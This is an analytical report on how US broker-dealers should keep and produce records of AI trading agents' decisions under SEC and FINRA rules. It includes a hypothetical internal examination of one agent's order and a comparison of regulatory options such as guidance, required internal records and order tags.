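Neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether a prompt or a model's output counts as a record, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026). Securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers on a July panel agreed that there are no retention rules specific to AI, but said existing duties generally apply, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026).

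The category most likely to include prompts is the firm's communications "relating to its business as such", which covers internal messages as well as those the firm sends and receives. The firm must keep a trader's message telling a colleague to sell XYZ, and it would be odd if the firm could delete the same message because the trader had sent it to an AI agent. When the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the firm has also sent the prompt to another company and received a reply.

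On the other side, a communication normally passes between people. Firms don't file search terms or spreadsheet formulas as correspondence, and most of an agent's requests to a model are more like those than like letters. Seller-07 could send thousands of requests a day that nobody reads. FINRA's advice to store prompt and output logs is also optional, which suggests that no rule already requires it, though the advice doesn't interpret the rules.

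When it amended Rule 17a-4, the SEC (2022) explained that one of the storage requirements applies to final records, not to drafts or iterations that no rule otherwise requires firms to keep. A plan that Seller-07 considered and dropped looks very much like a draft. The output that set an order's terms looks less like one. The SEC was also discussing how to store required records, not which AI text counts as a required record.

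Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* describes a hypothetical compliance officer who asks ChatGPT to draft a procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the responses. FINRA then accuses the firm of failing to keep records and failing to supervise the officer. That firm at least has the finished procedure. A firm that loses a trading agent's prompts and output may have no other evidence of why the agent traded.

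The likely answer therefore depends on the material.

| Material | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's instruction to an agent | Required | It is a business message, and perhaps an order instruction |
| A standing prompt that contains a trading limit | Probably required | It is part of the firm's risk controls |
| A request from a customer's agent | Probably required | The firm received it in the course of its business |
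| A request that software sends to an outside model | Unclear | It leaves the firm, but no person wrote or read it |
| Final output that sets an order's terms | Unclear | The memorandum contains the terms but not the text |
| Intermediate output | Probably not required | It resembles a draft |
| Tool results, such as quotes and news | Probably not required | They are general information, not messages to the firm |

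In June, U.S. Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended transaction logs for agents, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's books-and-records duties.

A firm may delete a log that isn't a required record, but if it keeps the log, it may still have to produce it. SEC staff can request any of a broker-dealer's records that are subject to examination, including those it had no duty to keep.

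For now, a firm should treat the whole decision log as a required record and keep it for at least three years, the same period as the order memorandum. Deleting routine decisions after 90 days could break the rule if regulators later decide that the log consists of communications. The firm will then hold more personal data, however, and may have to include the log in its supervisory reviews of communications. Its procedures can say that it keeps the log as a precaution, without conceding that the rule requires it. Light, Dickstein and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Broker Dealers and Investment Advisers*, list recordkeeping of AI use and output among the main issues for broker-dealers, so firms' lawyers are likely to raise the question.

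### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

Before the 2022 amendments, firms had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). Many firms ran a separate archive just for this purpose. According to the SEC, examiners usually received data from the firm's everyday systems because it was easier to retrieve, and asked for the archive when they suspected someone had altered a record.

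Since January 2023, firms have been able to use an audit trail instead. They may then change or delete a record, but the system must log every change with its date and time and be able to re-create the original. It must also identify the individual who made the change, "if applicable". The SEC added those words after a commenter pointed out that automated processes often make the changes. When an agent creates or changes a record, the firm should enter the system and version codes in place of a name.

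**WORM storage** suits the decision log because nobody should need to change an entry after it is written. The SEC accepts software that prevents overwriting for the whole retention period, so the firm doesn't need special disks. The log grows all day, and the firm can't lock a file while software is still adding to it, so it can close the file every minute, lock it and start another. This leaves at most a minute of entries unlocked. To correct a mistake, staff add a new entry that refers to the old one.

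**An audit trail** suits the register and the profiles, because owners and limits change and staff need to see the current version. But it may preserve less about an order than a firm expects. In the SEC's example of a blotter that updates with every trade, the audit trail has to cover only the finished daily record, not each earlier version. A firm that relied on the audit trail of its order memoranda to show forty price changes might therefore find only the finished memorandum, so the decision log has to capture those changes as they happen.

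A customer's account number that gets into a required record by mistake is hard to remove in either format. WORM storage prevents deletion, and an audit trail must allow the original record to be recreated. This is another reason to keep such details out of the log.

A hash chain alone satisfies neither the write-once, read-many (WORM) option nor the audit-trail option, because it can't prevent a change or restore the original. The SEC lets a firm use WORM for some records and an audit trail for others, so a firm could sensibly use WORM for the decision log and an audit trail for the register. Both systems must automatically verify that they have stored records completely and accurately, and each needs a backup or an equivalent safeguard.

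### Producing the records

When SEC staff ask for a record, the firm must "promptly" provide a legible, true, complete and current copy. It must also be ready to provide anything in its electronic system "immediately". The rule doesn't define either word in hours. The closest figure in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025) is 36 hours, the time a firm has to send records from a branch to its main office after a request. That interpretation covers only records kept at branches and is not a general allowance.

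The system must be able to produce each record both in a form that a person can read and in a "reasonably usable electronic format", meaning one that common software can open. One commenter thought either would be enough. The SEC disagreed because a huge spreadsheet is slow to search on paper, and an examiner who wants a single manual may just want to read it.

Unlike the printout, an agent's log is usually a large data file that a computer can search easily and a person can barely follow. For each order, the firm should be able to produce a one-page timeline, the underlying data, and a list explaining the fields. It must also keep and provide the information needed to find its records, which for these logs means the codes that link a decision to its orders.

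#### Who can get the records out

Someone must sign an undertaking to give regulators access to the firm's electronic records if the firm fails to provide them. Before 2022, the signer had to be an outside company. Now a member of senior management, called the designated executive officer, can sign instead. This officer may appoint up to two designated officers as substitutes and up to three specialists to help, but remains responsible for the undertaking.

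Each of these people must be able to get the records, either personally or through a specialist who reports to them. A specialist who knows the email archive may not know how to find the model request behind an order, so at least one of the three specialists should know the decision log. The specialists must be employees, so a vendor's engineer can't be one of them.

#### Records at a vendor

A company that prepares or holds required records for a broker-dealer must file a written undertaking with the SEC. In it, the company confirms that the records belong to the broker-dealer, agrees to surrender them on request and allows the SEC to examine them. Cloud providers objected that they couldn't promise this, because they run the servers while the broker-dealer controls the records. The SEC now lets them make a narrower promise not to obstruct access, if the broker-dealer can reach its records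 without the provider's help. A broker-dealer that has to ask the provider to send copies or decrypt files doesn't qualify.

If a firm's prompts are required records and its model provider has the only copy, the provider would have to file an undertaking, which a general-purpose AI company may refuse to do. The firm can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy. FINRA has found firms that didn't check whether their vendors could meet the recordkeeping requirements.

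### The order sent at 02:14

One question Li proposed for the SEC's roundtable was whether a firm could reconstruct an autonomous system's order, including the responsible entity, software version, delegated authority and supervisory response. A firm can check whether it is able to do this through an internal examination.

In this imaginary exercise, held in December 2026, a compliance officer plays the examiner. The staff receive only a time, 02:14 on October 15, and an order ID from the firm's CAT reports. Buyer-02 had placed an order to buy 4,000 shares of DEF at up to $52 each when the best offer was $50. Only 800 shares were available at $50, and the other 3,200 cost $52. The firm paid an average of $51.60 a share, for a total of $6,400 more than if it had bought them all at $50.

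| Question | Answer | Supporting documents | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| What system acted? | Buyer-02, version 1.4 | Gateway log and register of systems | 4 minutes |
| Under whose authority? | The broker-dealer, for its own account; the head of its trading desk as owner; Luis Ortega as overnight supervisor | Ownership entry and the handoff note Ortega accepted | 9 minutes |
| With what authority? | Up to $250,000 an order and $5 million in total, at no more than 2% above the best offer | Profile dated October 1 and the gateway's log of limit checks | 22 minutes, with a gap |
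| On what information and state? | A quote that was 38 minutes old, and a forecast the firm no longer has | Decision log and market-data archive | 95 minutes, with a gap |
| How could the firm contain it? | Ortega could pause it from home, and did so at 02:19 | Alert log and the record of September's night drill | 12 minutes |

The exercise took 142 minutes and produced a plausible explanation. Buyer-02 was using a quote from 01:36, when DEF cost about $52. The order was worth $208,000, which was within the size limit. But its price was 4% above the best offer, so the price check should have blocked it.

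**The first gap** is that nobody recorded why that check stayed off past midnight. According to the handoff note to Ortega, engineers had switched it off only until then, but the gateway's log shows that it was still off at 02:14. The firm has no record of a decision to extend the shutdown, and the profile lists the check as active. The engineers may have forgotten to turn it back on, or someone may have told them to wait. The gateway could prevent a repeat by restoring the check automatically at the deadline unless a named person extends the shutdown. The Market Access Rule requires controls against erroneous prices, so the compliance department also has to consider whether the firm broke the rule that night.

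The second gap is the missing forecast. It came from an outside service that deletes its files after 30 days, and the decision log stored only a link to the result. Nobody can now check whether the forecast showed a rise, which was the model's stated reason for buying. Losing the forecast may not have broken Rule 17a-4, because tool results probably aren't required records, but the firm still can't fully explain the trade.

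Staff spent most of the 95 minutes finding the old quote. The market-data archive didn't contain the decision ID, so they had to search by time and compare prices by hand.

### A test the firm can repeat

Checking one order can reveal a gap in the records, but not how common the gap is. A firm could examine 20 orders a quarter, ten chosen at random and ten chosen because they are likely to cause trouble. The second group might include overnight orders, cancelled orders, orders sent just after a version change, and one more than two years old. At 142 minutes each, 20 orders would take about 47 hours of staff time, though the time should fall as the firm fixes its records.

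The firm should score the groups separately, because only the random orders can show how often the record fails. If all ten random orders pass, the firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%. If all 40 pass over four quarters, that limit falls to about 7%, provided the firm's recordkeeping hasn't changed much. The firm should take no more than one order from each decision, because orders from the same decision share most of their evidence.

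| Measure | Suggested standard |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the system, its owner and its limits | 30 minutes |
| Time to answer all five questions | Four hours, including time spent waiting for vendors |
| Random orders with documents for the system, authority, limits and containment | All of them |
| Random orders fully answered | At least 38 of 40 over a year |

An order counts as fully answered only if documents support all five answers, agree with each other and existed when the system sent the order. The 02:14 order fails because only three of its answers are complete. The standard allows two failures a year because a tool result can go missing in an outage. The firm writes the other documents itself, so it has less excuse for losing them.

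The designated officers and specialists who would handle a real request should answer the simulated one. If they need help from the engineer who built the system, the firm should note that in the results, because the engineer may have left before a real examination. FINRA lists simulated examinations among effective practices for testing recordkeeping vendors, so the firm should include vendor-held records in the exercise.

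Some failures are visible before anyone tries to answer a question.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Orphan identifier: an order's system code isn't in the register | Someone started the system without registering it, or deleted its entry |
| Profile dated after the trade | The firm overwrote the old profile, or wrote one for the examination |
| Profile with an earlier date that staff entered after the trade | Someone backdated it |
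| Logs that staff can join only by time and size | One system doesn't store the decision or order ID |
| An order with no decision behind it | The system reached the gateway by a route that bypasses the log |
| A file that opens only in the vendor's software | The firm never tested an export |

Software can check every order each night for most of these signs, which leaves the quarterly sample for questions that need judgment. Suppose it checks 10,000 orders and can't find a decision for 60 of them. That is only 0.6%, but if all 60 came from one copy of Buyer-02, the firm should pause that copy until it knows why.

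After a repair, the firm should test the failed orders again, along with some new ones, because staff may have fixed only the cases they knew about. It should also keep its notes, because Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep internal audit working papers for three years. A real examiner may therefore read about the missing price-check entry and ask when the firm fixed it.

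## Whether regulators should require the record

A broker-dealer can build and test an accountability record without waiting for a new rule. A competitor that doesn't will save money, at least until something goes wrong. Regulators have to decide whether to leave the choice of keeping a record to each firm. They have four main options.

| Option | What a firm would have to do | What a regulator would gain |
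|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing rules | Nothing new | Nothing new, though examiners could ask harder questions |
| Issue guidance | Consider suggested practices, or follow an official reading of a current rule | A common standard for examinations |
| Require an internal record | Keep answers to Li's five questions and produce them on request | The missing answers, one firm at a time |
| Require a tag on each order | Put a system code in order messages or audit-trail reports | A way to find a system's orders without asking the firm |

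### Where US regulators stand

In May 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, rejected the idea that AI requires an entirely new set of rules. He said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC won't dictate which models they use or "cement today's technology as the standard for tomorrow." He also acknowledged that opaque models make it harder to tell who made a decision and how, and that errors could spread quickly if much of the industry uses the same tools. An accountability record would help with opacity but do little about errors that spread between firms.

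SEC chairman Atkins told senators in February that people were "still experimenting" with agents and that it was probably too early to tell what was happening at broker-dealers, according to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing*. By late September, Robinhood was opening trading agents to all its customers. Atkins's July statement on the SEC's regulatory agenda covers crypto-assets, public companies and private markets, according to Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Makes Statement on 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no planned rule on agent trading in it.

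For now, the SEC is relying on examinations. In fiscal 2027 its examiners will review firms' procedures for monitoring AI in several areas, including trading functions, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026). They will also look at trading algorithms and at how firms manage extended trading hours. WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) adds that the SEC's examinations division is working harder to understand how the growing use of generative AI affects outcomes. The SEC (2026) stressed that its list of priorities isn't exhaustive, so an examiner could ask all five of Li's questions, although no rule requires the firm to have all the answers.

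FINRA also applies its rules without regard to technology, but it has begun asking firms about AI. In *Regulatory Notice 26-15*, a request for comment on best execution published on July 24, it asks how they use AI to handle, route or execute orders, according to Mondaq (2026). It also asks whether a smart order router with built-in best-execution logic should count as a review of each order, which would spare the firm a separate periodic review. Sidley's *"FINRA Forward" Turns its Focus to Best Execution* (2026) points out that the notice proposes no change to the text of the best-execution rule.

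The request responds partly to an SEC proposal to rescind Rule 611, which generally prevents trades at prices worse than the best displayed on another market. If the SEC rescinds the rule, routers will have more freedom in choosing venues, so firms will have more routing decisions to explain. A record of why a learned venue ranker picked a venue would become more useful. The comment period for FINRA's notice closed on September 25.

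### Questions from Congress and the public

In June, a group of House Democrats sent Atkins a letter with 13 questions about trading agents (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Some of the questions concern transaction logs and brokers' books and records. The members also asked whether the agent or its provider must keep records of transactions and recommendations, and whether the SEC has studied particular models' ability to comply with recordkeeping rules. Their last question was whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

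The letter has seven signatures, but the accompanying press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), lists an eighth signer, Brittany Pettersen. The members asked for written answers by July 31. On August 13, elmerdata.ai could find no public reply, and none seems to have appeared since. That may mean little, because the signers belong to the minority party and can't compel an answer, and agencies often reply to such letters late or in private.

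The same blog identifies a gap in Atkins's principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy. When a customer connects one company's agent to an account at a broker, it isn't obvious whether the customer, the agent's company or the broker deployed it. The broker can at least record who made the connection and on what terms, whoever turns out to be liable.

Members of the public have proposed more drastic measures. In petition 4-916, filed in July, Achiaw asks the SEC to ban the commercial sale of trading algorithms that place orders through an API, an interface that lets one program send instructions to another. Achiaw fears that many accounts running the same algorithm could set off a surge like GameStop's. The ban would remove many ordinary tools, but a free program, or one that a broker built for its own customers, could still spread just as widely.

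*Petition for Rulemaking to Establish a Regulatory Pathway for Qualified Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar, 2026; Petition 4-921) would instead let AI systems qualify for securities work. They would take competency exams and operate through a "Responsible AI Entity", which would identify each system and its material versions, keep books and records, preserve relevant AI-generated communications and report serious incidents. These duties overlap with Li's proposal, and the SEC could adopt them without letting AI systems take licensing exams.

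Each petition comes from one person, and the SEC's list of petitions showed no public comments on either by early October. The petitions are evidence of concern about trading agents, but not of industry support for any particular remedy.

### Leaving the rules as they are

Existing rules already cover an agent's orders, and relying on them costs nothing extra. They also accommodate products that nobody has thought of yet. A rule written in June 2026 might have concentrated on outside agents that customers connect to a brokerage account, but three months later Robinhood launched an agent inside its own app. No one has published a case in which a broker-dealer tried and failed to reconstruct an agent's order, so the SEC would be writing a rule before there is evidence that one is needed.

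A technology-neutral rule can have very uneven effects. The order memorandum, for instance, has a field for a trader but none for a system like Seller-07. A firm can therefore record less about its decisions by automating them, without breaking the recordkeeping rule.

Defenders of the current rules can reply that an examiner only has to ask the firm which system sent the order, but the firm may not have recorded this. In that case, the examiner can accuse the firm of poor supervision but still can't find out what happened.

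### What guidance could settle

Regulators can issue guidance more quickly than a rule and revise it more easily. The UK has chosen guidance for AI in finance. According to Dechert (2026), the FCA published guidance in autumn 2026 that applies existing duties on consumer protection, governance and operational resilience to AI. It gives examples of good and poor practice but imposes no detailed requirements, and its expectations vary by firm. Dechert's summary includes nothing specific to trading agents. However, the PRA already expects the algorithmic trading firms it supervises to keep an inventory of their algorithms.

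In the US, strong logging and audit capabilities are becoming baseline expectations for agents even without formal rule changes, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. More suggestions from FINRA would therefore add little. An official interpretation would be far more useful because it would clarify what a binding rule already requires. For example, firms' lawyers currently have to guess whether Rule 17a-4 requires a firm to keep the prompt and model output behind an order, and the SEC could state whether it does.

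An SEC interpretation could also do harm if it were too broad. If every request from software to a model counted as a business communication, a firm whose system makes thousands of requests a day would have to keep a record of each one, though most would be trivial. The SEC could limit its interpretation to requests and outputs that led to placing, changing or cancelling an order.

Careless firms won't follow guidance that only suggests practices, so it may have the least effect on the firms the SEC most needs to change. Examiners can narrow the gap between careful and careless firms by treating a widely adopted practice as evidence of what a reasonably designed supervisory system includes. But this would make the guidance partly compulsory without the public comment and cost analysis that a new rule receives. If regulators intend to penalize firms for not keeping a record, a rule is the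 fairer way to tell them.

### Requiring an internal record

A rule would make the most difference at firms with a reason not to keep good records. National Law Review warns that documents a firm produces in an examination may later serve as evidence in enforcement actions or private lawsuits. A firm that logs every decision by Buyer-02 is collecting evidence that others could use against it, while a competitor with poor logs has less to hand over. Requiring the same record from both would remove the competitor's advantage.

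The cost would fall hardest on small firms. Suppose it takes 300 hours of staff time to set up a register, logs and storage, plus 40 hours for each system, at $150 an hour. A firm with 12 systems would pay $117,000, or $9,750 per system. A firm with one system would pay $51,000. These figures are illustrative and leave out annual upkeep, but any requirement with a large fixed cost has the same effect. Li's idea of scaling the duties by risk would help.

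A rule also needs a clear boundary, and the SEC had trouble drawing one in 2023. It proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics" to address conflicts of interest in technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. The proposal would have covered even some spreadsheets, according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination* (2026), and the SEC withdrew it in 2025. The House letter urges the SEC to revisit the issues the proposal raised. A record rule could meet the same opposition if its definition covered every program that splits an order into smaller ones.

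Atkins's concern about locking in today's technology applies to any fixed list of fields. A rule requiring "prompts" would be useless for a learned venue ranker, and perhaps for whatever replaces language models. The SEC could instead require firms to be able to answer certain questions and let them decide which files to keep. It took a similar approach in 1994.

#### Rule 17a-23 and the trading systems of the 1990s

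By the early 1990s, some brokers were running automated systems on which customers could trade with each other or with the broker. The SEC knew little about these systems, because brokers mixed the trades with the rest of their business. Rule 17a-23, which took effect in June 1995, required brokers to keep daily summaries of each system's trading, a list of participants and a time-ordered record of every transaction. FINRA's *SEC Approves Recordkeeping And Reporting Requirements For Trading Systems Operated By Broker/Dealers* reprints the SEC's reasons for the rule and its answers to ten comment letters.

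Some commenters objected that brokers already kept these records. The SEC agreed that they kept much of the information, but replied that no one could readily separate one system's activity from the rest. It didn't require a separate archive, as long as a broker could promptly produce the information in the form the rule specified. Two commenters feared that the rule would penalize brokers for automating. Only one commenter complained of an undue financial burden, and none supplied enough information to estimate the cost. The SEC dropped a requirement to record applicants a system had turned away, and let brokers use another measure of trading interest where a count of orders didn't suit their system.

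The rule's advance-notice requirement would work badly for agents. Brokers had to report a material change to the SEC at least 20 days before making it, unless that was commercially impracticable. The firm with 12 systems would have about 62 changes to report each year. It would have to either leave known faults in place for weeks while it waited or use the exception routinely.

The SEC later replaced Rule 17a-23 under Regulation ATS, its framework for alternative trading systems. Atkins cites that framework as a model of patience, in which the SEC issued no-action letters (assurances that staff wouldn't recommend enforcement), let the market develop and only then wrote a rule to suit it. His account omits that the no-action letters generally required extra recordkeeping and reporting, and that Rule 17a-23 then extended such duties to automated trading systems as a class. The SEC was therefore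 collecting records years before it settled on a permanent framework.

Rule 17a-23 is a limited precedent, however. It covered systems where trades took place and excluded those that only routed orders elsewhere, so it would not have applied to Seller-07. The required records showed what was traded but not why. The 1994 release also does not show whether the SEC later found these records useful in designing Regulation ATS.

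#### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The CFTC, which regulates futures, had a much harder time. In November 2015 it voted unanimously to propose new standards for automated traders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators propose tighter rules for high-speed traders* (2015). The proposal, the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), or Regulation AT, combined risk controls, transparency measures and other safeguards. It would have required some traders with direct electronic access to markets to register, and would have given the CFTC access to their source code.

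The CFTC's proposed access to source code drew fierce opposition. In an article for Markets Media, a former CFTC commissioner called the code "the secret sauce" of private firms and objected to the agency obtaining it. Other critics thought the proposal was too big. According to DSG's (2016) summary of the comment letters, several exchanges and industry groups asked the CFTC to split it up, and some wanted the agency to deal with pre-trade risk controls first. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020.

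A record requirement is easier to attack when it comes with registration and access to trade secrets. But Li's version leaves out source code, so the episode doesn't show that firms would fight it as hard. The episode also doesn't show that the source-code provision alone defeated the proposal, which had many other parts.

The same dispute could arise over prompts that contain a firm's strategy. Regulators could let firms keep the prompts until an examiner needs them to explain a particular order. They could also promise confidentiality, as the SEC did for the reports it collected under Rule 17a-23.

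### A tag on every order

A tag would make regulators less dependent on a firm's own records. EU and Indian rules already require identifying codes for algorithms. If a US tag identified outside agents as well as brokers' own systems, the SEC could see when customers of ten brokers were following the same agent.

To get that benefit, someone would have to give each outside agent a single code and keep the list of codes up to date. Brokers and venues would also have to carry the new field. The SEC seems unlikely to add it to the CAT, since its November proposal would leave the data mostly unchanged.

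Li objects that a public label marking orders as "AI" would be unreliable, because some systems sold as AI have very little freedom, and strategies run by people can also move together. Supporters could reply that the tag needn't mention AI and could carry just a code that the regulator can look up in the firm's register. That would resolve the objection, but the regulator would again depend on the firm.

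A cheaper method would provide much of the same information. Suppose the SEC suspects that one outside agent, Northlake, caused a sudden fall in XYZ. It could ask each broker which accounts had Northlake connected that day, then find those accounts' orders in the CAT. This might take days instead of minutes, and it works only if brokers keep a record of each connection. That is probably good enough for investigations after the event. A tag would be worth its cost only if regulators intended to watch individual agents while they traded.

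### When many sound systems react alike

Li, the House Democrats and Achiaw all worry about a risk that no single firm's record can address. Suppose 40 firms each run a well-supervised system that can sell XYZ. All 40 systems read the same bad report about a supplier at the same time, and each sells 25,000 shares in the next ten minutes. Together they sell 1 million shares of a stock that normally trades 200,000 in that time, and the price collapses. An examiner who visited every firm would pass all 40, because each would have a registered system, a named owner, orders within its limits and a plausible reason for selling.

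The selling can also cause more selling, even if no one coordinates or breaks a rule. In Li's account, the first sales push down the price and reduce the number of displayed orders. Other systems treat the fall as new information and sell or cancel their own orders. Stop-loss orders and margin limits may take effect just as the firms that usually provide liquidity withdraw.

Similar trading by many firms caused problems in markets long before language models. elmerdata.ai cites portfolio insurance, an automatic selling strategy that worsened the 1987 crash, and the funds that sold similar holdings together in August 2007. SEC staff (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though studies had found that some types may worsen periods of stress. Language models could add a new source of similarity, because firms with different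 strategies and no contact with each other may rely on the same few models.

Regulators would have to look for such behavior across the whole market. Li suggests measuring how closely the direction of participants' orders matches, whether they cancel at the same moment and how quickly they react to news. The regulator would compare these measures with past values for each group of stocks, adjusting for volume and ordinary events. Without that adjustment, a monitor would raise an alarm every time investors sensibly sold after bad news.

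The CAT could supply the orders for this analysis, and firms' internal records could help explain them. In the XYZ example, suppose the SEC asks all 40 firms which model their systems used, and 34 name the same one. If only 30% of comparable firms that didn't sell were using that model, it may well have contributed to the selling, although the sellers might also have shared a news feed or a strategy. The comparison works only if firms record the provider's own names for its models and data, because nobody outside a firm can tell which model "Seller-07, version 3.2" refers to. This is a good reason for a rule to standardize a few fields, even if it leaves the rest to firms.

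Because preventing a collapse is more useful than explaining one afterward, Li also proposes joint stress tests in which several systems face the same stale data or vendor failure. Under this proposal, FINRA or another coordinating body could restrict a trading window even when no firm had exceeded its own limits. Such powers would need a separate rule, since they have little to do with recordkeeping.

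#### Project Logos

It is still unclear how strongly shared models would push trading in one direction. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, began an experiment on the question in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some asset managers follow fixed rules and others rely on language models. The researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide their money among investments and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to test possible interventions and behavior under stress.

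BIS lists the project as ongoing and has reported no results on its project page. The results may not settle the XYZ example, because the project studies which investments the managers choose, while a sudden collapse also depends on how fast each system sells and which one cancels its orders first.

### How the SEC could decide

The SEC could find out fairly cheaply whether firms can explain the orders their autonomous trading systems place. Its examiners could choose 50 broker-dealers at random from those that run such systems and ask each to reconstruct one order. If 20 couldn't identify which version of the system placed the order or recover the data it acted on, the failure rate among all such firms would probably be between about 27% and 54%. Voluntary practice would then look inadequate. If only two failed, a new rule would be hard to justify.

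The SEC can say whether prompts and outputs that lead to orders are required records without waiting for that result. It could also use the "innovation exemption" that Atkins has discussed, which would let companies try new products temporarily and within limits. The SEC could make an internal record a condition of the exemption, as its staff did with the no-action letters for trading systems. Companies that wanted the exemption would then agree to keep the record, and the SEC would learn what keeping it costs.

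If many firms failed the test, the best rule would require an internal record only for systems with real discretion and scale the duties by risk. It would not require firms to give advance notice of changes or tag orders. The SEC has the power to impose such a rule on broker-dealers, as it did with Rule 17a-23. Its power over companies that build agents but aren't registered with it is much less clear, and requiring records from them may take an act of Congress.
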